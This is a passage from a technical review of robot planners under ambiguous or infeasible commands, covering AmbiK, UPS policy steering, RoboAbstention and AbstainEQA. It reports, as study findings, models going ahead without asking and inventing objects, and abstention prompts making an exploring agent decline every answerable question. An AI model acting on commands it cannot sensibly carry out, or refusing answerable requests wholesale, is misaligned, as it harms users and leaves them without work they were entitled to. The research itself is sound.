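The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers calibrated on 100 examples, half clear and half ambiguous, with a target of 80%, and tested on 800. The prompt included the earlier steps and the text of the next one, such as storing fruit in "the food storage container". The model only had to propose and rank specific actions for that step, not plan the whole task.

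### Set growth and help rates

The main measure for pairs is how often the ambiguous command has a larger prediction set than the clear one. The help rate here is the share of commands whose prediction set contains more than one action.

| Model | Method | Pairs in which the set grew | Help rate, clear | Help rate, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | KnowNo | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | LAP | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
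| GPT-3.5 | LofreeCP | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | KnowNo | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | LAP | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | LofreeCP | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | KnowNo | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | LAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | LofreeCP | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | KnowNo | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAP | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | LofreeCP | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

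AmbiK's text understates the results in its table. According to the text, no method except LofreeCP reached 10% on set growth, but KnowNo and LAP exceeded 10% in seven of their eight rows here.

The help rates are the stronger evidence that the methods failed. Most combinations of method and model triggered requests for help almost never or almost always. The others had moderate help rates, but the rates were about the same for clear commands as for preference commands. LofreeCP with GPT-3.5 even had a lower help rate when help was needed than when it wasn't.

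The growth rates are harder to interpret, because sets can also grow by chance. If ambiguity had no effect, sets would shrink as often as they grew:

growth rate = (1 − share of pairs with equal set sizes) / 2

A growth rate of 0.40 could therefore mean that 40% of sets grew, 40% shrank and 20% stayed the same. The paper doesn't report how often sets shrank. For KnowNo with Llama-3-8B, the help rate was about the same for clear and ambiguous commands, which suggests that much of the growth was random.

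A higher growth rate isn't always better, either, because the measure pools all three types, while the robot should usually ask only about preference commands. A robot that asked about every preference command and no others would have a growth rate of at most 0.42.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. By the paper's definition, growth counts only if the clear command's set isn't empty, so a set that has grown contains at least two actions. But KnowNo with GPT-4 had a help rate of zero for every type of command, so practically none of its sets contained two or more actions. Its growth rate of 0.16 must come from sets that grew from zero actions to one, which shouldn't count, or from a different run. Growth from zero to one would also be the wrong result under KnowNo's original rules, because the robot would ask for help with the clear command and act on the ambiguous one.

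For preference commands about objects, Ivanova and colleagues also measured overlap, which is the number of actions shared by the prediction set and the true set of alternatives, divided by the number in either. No method reached 20%. A planner that always chose one of two valid options, such as only the glass mug when the ceramic mug was also valid, would have scored 50%, so many prediction sets must have been empty or contained the wrong actions.

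### Are the token probabilities to blame?

Ivanova and colleagues attribute the low help rates to overconfidence. They believe the models, especially GPT, give their first choice a much higher probability than the rest, so the set rarely contains more than one action. They connect this to earlier findings that models trained on human feedback tend to be overconfident, and conclude that token probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty.

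The published cut-offs partly support this explanation. For KnowNo, the cut-off is 1.00 with both GPT models and 0.17 with Llama-3-8B. The help rates make sense only if these cut-offs are minimum probabilities. With a minimum that rounds to 1.00, the set contains one action if the model is almost certain and none otherwise, so it can't contain two, however ambiguous the command is.

But the probabilities may carry information that the help rate misses. The original KnowNo also asks for help when the set is empty, whereas Ivanova and colleagues count only sets with more than one action. They print the sets for three randomly chosen pairs, one of each type, using GPT-3.5. In all three, KnowNo's set contained one action for the clear command and none for the ambiguous one. The original KnowNo would have acted on every clear command and asked about every ambiguous one, but the benchmark recorded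 no growth in the sets and no requests for help. Three pairs are far too few to estimate a rate, and only the preference command called for a question. Still, these examples suggest that the model's confidence fell when the command became ambiguous.

Overconfidence also can't explain the Llama results, since KnowNo with Llama-3-8B asked for help on about half of all commands, clear or not. Token probabilities don't seem to be the main problem either, because LofreeCP doesn't use them and did little better. Its growth rates were only 0.01 to 0.04 above KnowNo's on three of the models and far lower on Llama-2-7B. Binary, which asks the model to state its certainty, worked no better. It labelled the clear command "certain" and the ambiguous one "uncertain" in 3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 17% at best.

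Tests outside robotics suggest that models have a more general difficulty with ambiguity. *Correct-Detect* (2025) includes a test with 62 pairs of clear and ambiguous items, in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. When asked directly whether the first sentence was ambiguous, the models recognised at most 21% of the ambiguous cases. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes a different problem in question answering, where models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. A low help rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model missed the ambiguity.

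### Longer tasks, calibration and keyword matching

AmbiK's tasks are more complicated than those designed for KnowNo, averaging about 23 objects per scene and seven steps per plan, compared with three or four objects and a single step. To test whether the longer plans caused the poor results, Ivanova and colleagues removed the earlier steps from the prompts for GPT-3.5 and measured the share of the right action's expected keywords that appeared in the prediction set. For preference commands, this share fell from 6% to 2% with KnowNo and from 10% to 8% with LAP, and stayed at 11% with LofreeCP. The earlier steps therefore didn't cause the poor results, though the large number of objects could still be a problem.

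The small calibration set probably isn't the main cause. With 100 examples and a target of 80%, the standard deviation of coverage across samples is about 4 percentage points. Mixing clear and ambiguous examples affects the cut-off, but the same cut-off applies to both commands in a pair, so the ambiguous one could still get a larger set.

Keyword matching could cause further errors. The scoring program searches the proposed actions for strings such as "glass" and accepts only the alternatives that the annotators listed, so an unexpected synonym counts as a failure. A keyword in the wrong place can also count as a success. These errors affect the keyword score, probably the overlap, and also calibration, which needs to identify the right action in each example.

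Some results also suggest a problem in the scoring or data processing. The two baselines use the same prompt to generate their single action, yet on clear commands with GPT-4, Binary found 69% of the expected keywords and No Help found none. LAP with GPT-3.5 found 2% of the keywords for clear commands in the main results but 41% in the follow-up on earlier steps. The published cut-offs for LAP range from 1.18 to 3.35, but the original LAP score is a product of two probabilities and can't exceed 1, so this version must have used a different scale. These discrepancies make it hard to say how much of the failure is due to the methods themselves.

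In the rerun on its own kitchen data, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 succeeded on 79% of tasks and asked for help on about 80% (the appendix gives 85%). These results are close to what Ren and colleagues found with a similar model, which gives some reassurance about the code. But by Ivanova and colleagues' count, only 170 of the 300 commands in that dataset are ambiguous. If the robot asked about 240 of the 300, it asked about at least 70 of the 130 unambiguous ones. KnowNo's success there relied on asking often, so it wasn't good evidence that KnowNo could tell clear commands from ambiguous ones.

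### Coverage without discrimination

KnowNo guarantees only how often the prediction set contains the right action, so its guarantee can hold even when a planner distinguishes poorly between clear and ambiguous commands. For example, a planner that keeps every option for every command can reach full coverage, even though its sets don't grow when a command becomes ambiguous.

The low keyword scores are a separate problem. On clear commands with GPT-4, KnowNo's sets contained only 9% of the expected keywords. This measure isn't quite the same as coverage, but 9% is far below the 80% target. It is also hard to reconcile with the cut-off. A minimum probability of 1.00 at a target of 80% implies that the model was almost certain of the right action in about four out of five calibration examples. If the test commands were similar and scored in the same way, about the same share of test sets should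 have contained the right action.

One possible cause is that the prompts list only options A to D and omit KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the model doesn't propose the right action, no cut-off can put it in the set. Copying the cut-off from the calibration script into the test script, which users of Ivanova and colleagues' published code have to do by hand, could also have introduced an error, although nothing shows that anyone made one.

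### Later uses of AmbiK

The models in the original test are now several generations old, and later work provides only indirect evidence about newer ones. Derner used the 171 remaining preference pairs in the CATWAY experiments with three current small models, but combined the results with those for commands from other datasets. In this mixed household test, Gemma 4 without reasoning labelled 199 commands "clear" in all ten answers and was wrong about 38 of them. Derner notes that some reference labels may be debatable, but complete agreement between answers still isn't reliable evidence that a command is clear.

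*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) reused 373 of AmbiK's preference commands to study whether models can learn what a user likes. It replaced the original answers with those of one invented user, because different annotators had expressed different preferences for the same kind of item. So in the original test, a model could not tell from the scene whether the user wanted the ceramic or the glass mug. A robot that has learned a user's preferences might know, and not need to ask.

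## Uncertainty-aware policy steering: act, ask or call for human intervention

KnowNo and the methods derived from it choose between written plans and assume the robot can carry out the one they pick. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy drop this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), chooses between movements the robot's controller proposes, so its options depend on the robot's abilities as well as the user's wishes. A single calibrated prediction set then determines whether the robot acts, asks the user or calls for a person to step in.

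### From movements to multiple choice

The controller, or policy, is a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. It was trained to imitate 100 to 120 human demonstrations. Its output is partly random, so given the same image, it may put a cup in the left bin one time and in the right bin the next. It never receives the user's command, so another component has to pick a movement that fits the command. This is called policy steering.

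Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, explain why steering can work. A failure doesn't always mean that the policy is incapable of the right movement, because the policy may simply give that movement too little probability. Their system, Forewarn, samples several plans, predicts the result of each and has a VLM pick the best. UPS adds calibration, questions and calls for help:

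1. The policy proposes ten movement plans. It produces only a short burst of movement at a time, and most bursts look alike at first. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what the cameras will see, therefore imagines the result of each burst, and the policy continues from the imagined image.
2. A VLM describes each imagined result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole."
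3. The system merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above".
4. Another VLM gives each option a probability, and the system keeps the options that reach a calibrated cut-off.

In the last step, the VLM first lists what the user might mean. It then estimates how likely each meaning is and how well each option fits it:

P(option | command) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | command)

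Suppose the command is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten plans use the right-hand hole. A VLM that scores the options directly strongly favours that hole. If it first considers that the user may be left-handed, it gives more probability to "none of the above". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the user is equally likely to be right- or left-handed, and the right-hand hole gets 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The right-hand hole and "none of the above" then get 0.5 each overall.

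The VLM writes these probabilities out as numbers. Yuan and colleagues also tried token probabilities, which KnowNo uses, but these often favoured certain answer letters. In simulation, no version that used token probabilities reached the target coverage with a reasonable number of questions.

### One set, three responses

The robot's response depends on what is in the set:

- If the set contains a single movement plan and nothing else, the robot executes it.
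- If the set contains more than one option, the robot asks the user. It rewrites the command to include the answer and scores the options again, until only one remains.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot picks one of its plans at random and asks a person to correct the movement by remote control.

The table shows one example of each. The probabilities come from Yuan and colleagues, and the cut-off of 0.35 is an assumption that fits their calibration data.

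| Option | "Back left corner" | "Dominant-hand side" | "Front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Block in the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Block in the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Options kept | Back left | Back left, back right | None of the above |
| Response | Execute | Ask "left or right?" | Call a person |

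In the third example, the board does have front holes, but the demonstrations covered only the back ones. A person can guide the arm to the front left hole, and the system uses the correction as training data. A small extra network learns the difference between the person's movements and the policy's, and a classifier learns when to apply that difference. The original policy stays unchanged and still supplies half of the later samples on its own, so that the robot keeps its earlier abilities. Because the retrained robot proposes different movements, the cut-off must be recalibrated.

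### An action together with "none of the above"

In the dominant-hand example where every plan uses the right hole, the set contains both the right hole and "none of the above". UPS has no separate rule for this case. The robot asks the user because the set has more than one option.

Asking a question makes sense here, as it did when only one of the two cups was within reach. If the user answers "right", the robot can act. If the user answers "left", only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot calls for human intervention. The question should mention that the robot can only carry out the "right" option, but the prompt used to generate the question doesn't include that instruction.

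The same set can also arise when the command isn't ambiguous. Suppose the user wants the block pushed firmly into the left hole, but the description of the best plan includes only that the block is in the hole. The VLM might split its probability between that plan and "none of the above". The user knows what they want but can't tell whether the plan will achieve it, so they can only repeat the command, and under the rule the robot would keep asking. It would do better to sample new plans or have someone watch the attempt.

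Mixed sets also limit what the coverage guarantee means. A set counts as correct if it contains every correct option, even if it contains others too. The set "left bin, none of the above" therefore counts as correct whether or not the policy can reach the left bin. If the policy can reach it, the robot asks a needless question, and if it can't, the robot asks the user a question when it should call for human intervention. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure the right action or the right response, although Yuan and colleagues describe it that way. They don't report how often mixed sets occurred.

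### Why the score takes two minimums

For each calibration example, the score is:

κ = 1 − min over verification steps, min over acceptable options of P(option)

The first minimum extends the guarantee to the whole task, as in KnowNo. The second is new and applies where several options are acceptable. UPS uses the one with the lowest probability, while KnowNo uses the one with the highest. Suppose the VLM gives the right grasp 0.9, then gives the two bins 0.55 and 0.35, and both bins fit the command. KnowNo's score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and the UPS score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The higher score lowers the cut-off until both bins are usually in the set. Yuan and colleagues chose this strict form because they wanted the robot to ask rather than guess.

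The UPS score can make the robot ask a needless question when the user has no preference. For example, the paper labels the command "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable" as ambiguous, but it is clear under the definitions used here. KnowNo's score would let the robot choose either bin, while the UPS score is designed to make it ask.

The paper's description of the calibration scores implies that the minimum probability for the robot to keep an option is between 0.3 and 0.5. Half of the 80 calibration commands are ambiguous, with two acceptable options. These can't both have a probability above 0.5, so an ambiguous command can't score below 0.5. All but three of the ambiguous commands scored between 0.5 and 0.7, while nearly all the others scored below 0.5. For a target of 85%, the system uses the 69th-lowest score, which must lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and so corresponds to a probability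 between 0.3 and 0.5.

Such a cut-off works for two alternatives. With four equally plausible holes, each would get at most 0.25 and the set would be empty, and the rule specifies no action for an empty set. The guarantee doesn't prevent empty sets here, because it applies only to commands like those used for calibration.

### Experiments

The experiments covered three tasks. In simulation, an arm placed a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. A real arm put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", and inserted a block into one of two holes. Each task had 40 test commands. Half were specific, such as "Can you move it to the dirty bin?", and half were ambiguous, such as "just put the cup away". If none of the ten plans fulfilled a specific command, the case counted as incapable.

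#### Coverage and set size

Yuan and colleagues aimed for 85% coverage in each category, with two options in the set for ambiguous commands and one for all others. They tested three ways of getting probabilities from the VLM, each with three ways of building the set. Having the VLM consider the user's possible meanings and then applying conformal prediction gave the best balance on all three tasks. This combination reached at least 85% coverage and asked less often than the alternatives with similar coverage. When the VLM instead reasoned step by step before scoring the options, it often treated unambiguous commands as ambiguous, and some versions asked about nearly every command.

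There is little evidence on incapable cases. In simulation, the policy was incapable of placing the nut for five of the 20 specific test commands. With the real arm, there was one incapable case for grasping and five for placing. Even if the set included "none of the above" in all five placing cases, this would be compatible with a true inclusion rate of only 48%.

The VLM also got a lot of help from its prompts. In simulation, the prompt for listing possible meanings included a note that ambiguity often concerns an object's orientation and an instruction to focus on parts such as handles. The prompt for estimating their probabilities included an instruction to treat left- and right-handed users as equally likely. The results therefore don't show whether UPS would detect a kind of ambiguity that its designers hadn't expected.

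#### Success rates and the 30% improvement

The next table gives the percentage of commands the robot carried out successfully, with 20 trials per figure. The two DAgger methods are earlier ways of learning from human corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. EnsembleDAgger calls for a person when several copies of the policy disagree about the movement.

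| Method | Cup, specific | Cup, ambiguous | Block, specific | Block, ambiguous | Nut, specific | Nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| EnsembleDAgger, retrained | 40 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| HG-DAgger, retrained | 50 | 55 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Forewarn | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| UPS with questions | 85 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
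| UPS with questions, retrained | 90 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65 |

The paper reports a 30% improvement over uncalibrated steering in ambiguous scenarios. This matches the 30-percentage-point difference between Forewarn and the retrained UPS on the two real tasks, where success rates were 50% and 80% for the cup and 40% and 70% for the block. The difference is six trials out of 20 on each task, and half of it comes from retraining. Before retraining, UPS led Forewarn by 15 points on each real task, or 24 successes to 18 over 40 trials in total, which could easily be due to chance. In simulation, UPS led by 30 points even without retraining.

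Even the lead before retraining may not be due to calibration, because Forewarn can't ask questions. If users want each bin equally often, a robot that has to guess will be right about half the time, so Forewarn's 50% on the cup task is about the best it could do by guessing. A fairer baseline would have been an uncalibrated VLM that could also ask questions.

Success rates also leave out correct calls for help. On the 20 ambiguous cup commands, Forewarn acted and failed eight times. UPS with questions failed this way twice and correctly called for help five times. Counting those calls, it responded correctly to 18 of the 20 commands, which shows its advantage better than the success rate does. After retraining, UPS completed 16 of the 20 tasks, but in the other four it acted and failed without calling for help.

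#### The amount of human help

Yuan and colleagues measured human effort as the share of time steps during which a person controlled the robot.

| Method | Cup | Block | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

UPS needed the least help on every task, though only 0.01 less than HG-DAgger on the block task. The measure counts each question as a single time step, which probably understates the effort of reading and answering it. But it also leaves out the time people spend watching when they use HG-DAgger, so it understates the effort that method requires.

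The paper's suggestion that UPS collects better training data is less clearly supported. With the same number of corrected trials, retraining with HG-DAgger raised success on the cup task by 15 points for specific commands and 20 for ambiguous ones. UPS gained 5 and 15 points, although it started much higher. On the block task, UPS gained more than HG-DAgger. The final success rates don't isolate the value of the data, because UPS also benefits from choosing among ten plans and asking questions.

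### When a feasible action looks like incapability

"None of the above" means none of the ten descriptions fits the command. This can happen even if the robot can do what the user wants.

One possible reason is that none of the ten sampled movements was the right one. If the samples are independent and the policy produces the right movement with probability p each time, this happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 35% for p = 0.1 and 11% for p = 0.2.

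Bad luck probably explains few of the incapable cases in the experiments, though. The policy alone succeeded on 35% of the specific cup commands. If that were its chance of success in every scene, ten samples would all fail only about 1% of the time. But a quarter of the specific test commands were incapable cases at the placing stage. So either the chance of success varies a lot with the scene, or errors in the predictions and descriptions made some good plans look bad. The robot could carry out the same kinds of commands in other trials, such as moving the cup to the right bin, so the incapability wasn't a fixed property of the command.

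A robot may also be able to make movements that its policy rarely or never proposes. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that receives the command as well as the camera images. The robot had to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them in a container. Taking one sample at a time, it succeeded in 23.75% of 80 trials. Choosing the best of five samples raised this to 42.5%, and adding eight simple preset movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper, raised it to 66.25% without retraining. The presets never succeeded on their own, but they evidently supplied useful movements that the policy didn't propose. In a system like UPS, missing proposals could trigger a call for human help when a wider choice of movements would have been enough.

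The world model's predictions can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) had a robot slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. With ordinary predictions, steering did no better than the unsteered policy, because the world model predicted good results for risky movements. They then had the system score each movement by its worst plausible result, using conformal prediction to limit what counted as plausible. Success rose from 35% without steering to 70%, in 20 trials per method. When they removed a check that excluded unrealistic predictions, the system predicted failures even for safe movements. In UPS, an overly optimistic prediction could make the robot execute a movement that fails, while an overly pessimistic one could leave "none of the above" as the only option.

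The descriptions can also introduce errors. In the cup and nut tasks, the VLM is given only the final imagined image, which it compares with a few reference images. For the cup, it describes whether the cup is upright in one of the bins. If the user also asked the robot not to touch the rim, the description would omit whether the robot had touched it, and two plans that differ only in this respect could merge into one option.

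Calibration doesn't correct these errors. People label the calibration examples by marking which descriptions fit the command, so the guarantee concerns the choice between descriptions. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions always come true and that the descriptions are correct and complete. They attribute the lower success rates on the block and nut tasks to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

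### Incapable now or impossible here

A lone "none of the above" can have several causes, which call for different responses:

| Cause | Example with the block | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The right movement wasn't sampled | All ten plans use the right hole, though the policy can also reach the left | More samples or preset movements |
| The policy hasn't learned it | The demonstrations never covered the front left hole | Human corrections and retraining |
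| The robot's body or senses don't allow it | The hole is out of the arm's reach | A different robot or tool |
| The scene doesn't allow it | The hole is smaller than the block's peg | Declining and explaining why |

UPS is designed for the second cause, but it detects only the symptom that all four causes share. A command that the policy hasn't learned to carry out is infeasible only until retraining succeeds, so the "infeasible" label depends on the policy version as well as on the robot and the scene.

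*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, makes a related distinction between tasks that are impossible for an agent's type of body and tasks that are impossible with its available observations and actions. In both cases the agent should refuse. UPS has no option to refuse. If the hole is too small, the robot picks a plan that it has already judged unsuitable and asks a person to correct it. The person would probably see the problem, but the robot could have declined without moving. A successful correction proves that the robot's body can do the task, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it can't, because the person may have used the controls badly.

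In Derner's CATWAY test, the model instead judges feasibility from written scenes for a factory robot and a mobile robot. The scenes list every skill, location and object, and the model is told not to assume any others. It can then reject a command because the robot lacks the necessary skill, whatever movements a policy proposes. But sampled movements can reveal failures that a list of skills can't, such as a robot with a general insertion skill that keeps missing one particular hole. A robot could check the list first and sample movements only for commands that pass.

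The experiments with UPS didn't test commands that the policy could never carry out, however it was trained. Every specific command named a bin, hole or orientation covered by the demonstrations, so the incapable cases were all failures at tasks the policy had been trained to do.

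## RoboAbstention and ConflictVLA-Bench: what current robot models do with commands they should not execute

The systems described so far add a mechanism that makes a model abstain, such as a threshold on disagreement, a calibrated prediction set or a check of the scene. How much these mechanisms matter depends on what models do without them. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called RoboAbstention to test VLMs that write plans from a photograph. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests VLAs that move a simulated robot arm. Neither paper measures the models' uncertainty, but both show how often models without such a mechanism go ahead with commands they should not execute.

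### 6,069 commands from 1,250 photographs

Yeke and colleagues took 250 images from each of five robotics datasets and turned them into commands in three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first described each image in a fixed format, listing the visible objects with their colour, material, state, size and location, plus a few everyday objects that weren't there. A program with no learned parts then searched the description for reasons to abstain. For example, two objects of the same type could make a request for "the" object ambiguous, and an object larger than a container could not be put inside it. Finally, the program filled in one of 171 sentence templates. The benchmark keeps at most one command per category for each image.

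The last column below gives the average abstention rate of six models, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Category | Commands | Example | Suitable response | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 1,250 | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | Decline, or look elsewhere | 41.3% |
| Underspecified | 1,246 | "Move that over there" | Ask | 12.0% |
| Missing ability | 1,067 | "Does the orange smell bad?" | Decline | 17.9% |
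| Goal already met | 957 | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off | Tell the user | 11.6% |
| Contradiction | 837 | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | Decline | 23.7% |
| Ambiguous object | 420 | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", with several blocks | Ask | 2.6% |
| Personal preference | 242 | "Hand me my favorite drink" | Ask | 25.0% |
| Physically impossible | 50 | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | Decline | 9.3% |

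Yeke and colleagues call the fourth category "false premise", but in this report's terminology a request for a missing object also has a false premise. Commands whose goal is already met don't fit well under clear, ambiguous or infeasible. For example, the robot can't turn off a monitor that is already off, but the user has what they wanted.

The rules make it easy to trace why a command is in the benchmark, but they depend on Sonnet's description. If Sonnet overlooked an object, the program could label a feasible request infeasible. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge this and don't report a human check of the commands. Sonnet was also one of the six models in the test, and it would probably overlook the same objects when tested, so some labelling errors may have counted in its favour.

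### Planners that pick a target without asking

The prompt listed the planner's abilities and requested a concise, action-oriented account of how it would complete the task, but didn't mention asking or refusing. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the commands, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26.4%), Llama 4 Maverick (18.8%), Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (16.5%), GPT-5.4 (12.9%) and Qwen 3.5 27B (9.2%). Gemini Robotics ER's low rate is the most worrying because it is designed for controlling robots. Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, where the two smaller versions abstained on 14.2% and 12.5% of the commands.

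The models abstained far more often when an object was missing (41.3%) than when several objects matched the command (2.6%). GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of the 420 commands with an ambiguous object. The average abstention rate was 11.6% across the three categories where the robot should ask, because a single question would let it finish the task, and 28.4% across the four where it should decline.

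Some of the "ambiguous" commands may be clear, though. The program looked for commands about personal preferences only among duplicates that visibly differed, and it found suitable ones in 242 images, compared with 420 for ambiguous objects. In many of the other 178 images, the duplicates may have looked alike, and a user who wants one of two identical red bowls probably doesn't mind which. This can't explain much of the low rate, because even if all 178 commands were clear and the models never abstained on them, the rate on the rest would be only 4.5%.

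To see what the model did instead of abstaining, Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe and group GPT-5.4's 5,289 failures. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose one of several plausible targets, such as the block on the right, without noting the ambiguity. In 702 cases, the plan treated an uncertain object as clearly identified, and in 430 it included an object that wasn't there, such as a red card beside a box. In another 188, the model proposed a physical test the robot couldn't perform, such as squeezing an object to feel whether it was soft. The groups overlap in meaning, so their exact sizes matter less than their order.

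In another 287 failures, the robot planned to search for the missing object and then pick it up. These are less clearly mistakes, since one photograph can't show whether the object is behind the camera, and searching for it before picking it up is often the right thing to do. GPT-5.4 Mini also scored all the responses as "act" or "abstain", and its instructions allowed similar responses to be scored differently. "I would first scan the area to locate it" counted as abstention, but a plan to scan and then pick up the object could count as acting.

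The scoring instructions also counted a proposal to do something else as abstention. A robot that said it would bring a glass because there was no mug could therefore get credit for abstaining. GPT-5.4 Mini's labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 responses, so it applied the two categories reliably. But the categories don't separate questions from refusals, so the benchmark can't show whether a model recognised a command as ambiguous or as infeasible.

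### More reasoning, slightly less abstention

Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini abstained less often at the two highest levels of reasoning effort. Its abstention rate was 14.2% without reasoning, then 14.8%, 11.6% and 9.8% as effort increased. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to construct workarounds.

Almost the entire decline came from two categories. Between no reasoning and the highest reasoning level, abstention on missing objects fell from 12.7% to 4.6%, and on underspecified commands from 17.7% to 5.1%. These two account for 260 of the 267 abstentions lost. The other categories ended close to where they started, so reasoning didn't make the model less cautious in general. Abstention on missing abilities even rose from 25.6% to 40.9% at the low reasoning level before falling back. Reasoning seems instead to have helped the model find a referent for words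 like "that" and "there", or a substitute for an object that wasn't in the picture.

A related benchmark, AbstainEQA, gives a similar result for more models. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether models decline questions about indoor scenes that they can't answer from what they have seen, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when there are several white cabinets. Each of the 1,636 unanswerable questions has an answerable counterpart. In the largest version of Qwen3-VL tested with and without reasoning, which has 32 billion parameters, reasoning reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 31.3% to 21.7%. The precision figures imply that the model also declined fewer answerable questions with reasoning, about 2% compared with 4.5%. In smaller versions, reasoning reduced the share of unanswerable questions declined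 by less, and in the smallest it slightly increased it.

### Prompts that invite abstention

Prompting had a much larger effect than reasoning. Yeke and colleagues compared the original prompt with three alternatives on 1,000 of the RoboAbstention commands. The first added a policy listing when to abstain. The second added a general statement that abstaining is acceptable and nine worked examples. The third combined the policy with the examples.

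| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Abstention policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Policy and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The original rates therefore don't show that the models can't abstain. Much of the problem may be that the first prompt presented every command as a task to complete. The policy also covers all eight of the benchmark's categories, so the improvement may be smaller for problems that the prompt's designer didn't foresee.

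Every command in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The new prompts may have helped the models recognise bad commands, or they may have made them refuse more commands of every kind. The appendix doesn't show which happened, because it contains no test on executable commands. Its only executable command, to pick up a blue sponge beside a sink, is one of the nine worked examples in the prompt. The other eight all end in a refusal or a question.

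AbstainEQA includes the missing comparison. Wu and colleagues tested two prompts. The short one told the model to decide first whether to respond or abstain, and the detailed one gave definitions and rules for five kinds of unanswerable question. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM, for questions about recorded video, and an agent called HM-EQA for questions that required exploring a building. There are equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the published precision figures show how many answerable ones each system declined.

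| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Video, no added prompt | 29% | 9% |
| Video, short prompt | 76% | 58% |
| Video, detailed prompt | 62% | 41% |
| Exploration, no added prompt | 27% | 21% |
| Exploration, short prompt | 82% | 65% |
| Exploration, detailed prompt | 99% | 100% |

On the video questions, the share of correct decisions stayed at about 60% with all three prompts. The prompts mostly made the model decline more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. With the detailed prompt, the exploring agent would have looked almost perfect on a benchmark like RoboAbstention because it declined 183 of the 184 unanswerable questions, but it also declined all 184 answerable ones.

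These were small or older systems, and the models in RoboAbstention may be much better at telling commands apart. Introspective planning, which also relied on prompting, asked about most ambiguous commands and hardly any clear ones. Yeke and colleagues could easily check this, because their scene descriptions already list what is present. Replacing "rubber duck" with an object that appears only once in the image would often produce an executable command with otherwise the same wording.

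Wu and colleagues also tested people, who declined 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 42.8% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was widest when a description fitted several objects, where people declined 88.6% and no model exceeded 10.6%. People did worst on questions of taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful, declining 75.2%. The paper doesn't report how often people declined answerable questions, an omission it shares with RoboAbstention.

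A benchmark made up only of bad commands also can't be used to estimate how common they are. Wu and colleagues collected 500 questions from 50 people who had watched videos of indoor scenes, and found that 32.4% couldn't be answered from the video. If robot commands were similar, the robot should carry out about two-thirds of them, and a prompt that made it decline half of those would affect far more users than the figures for bad commands alone suggest.

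### Matched runs with valid and invalid premises

A planner produces text, so it can write "I don't see a duck." Most VLAs produce only movements, so the only way to judge how they respond to an infeasible command is to watch the arm.

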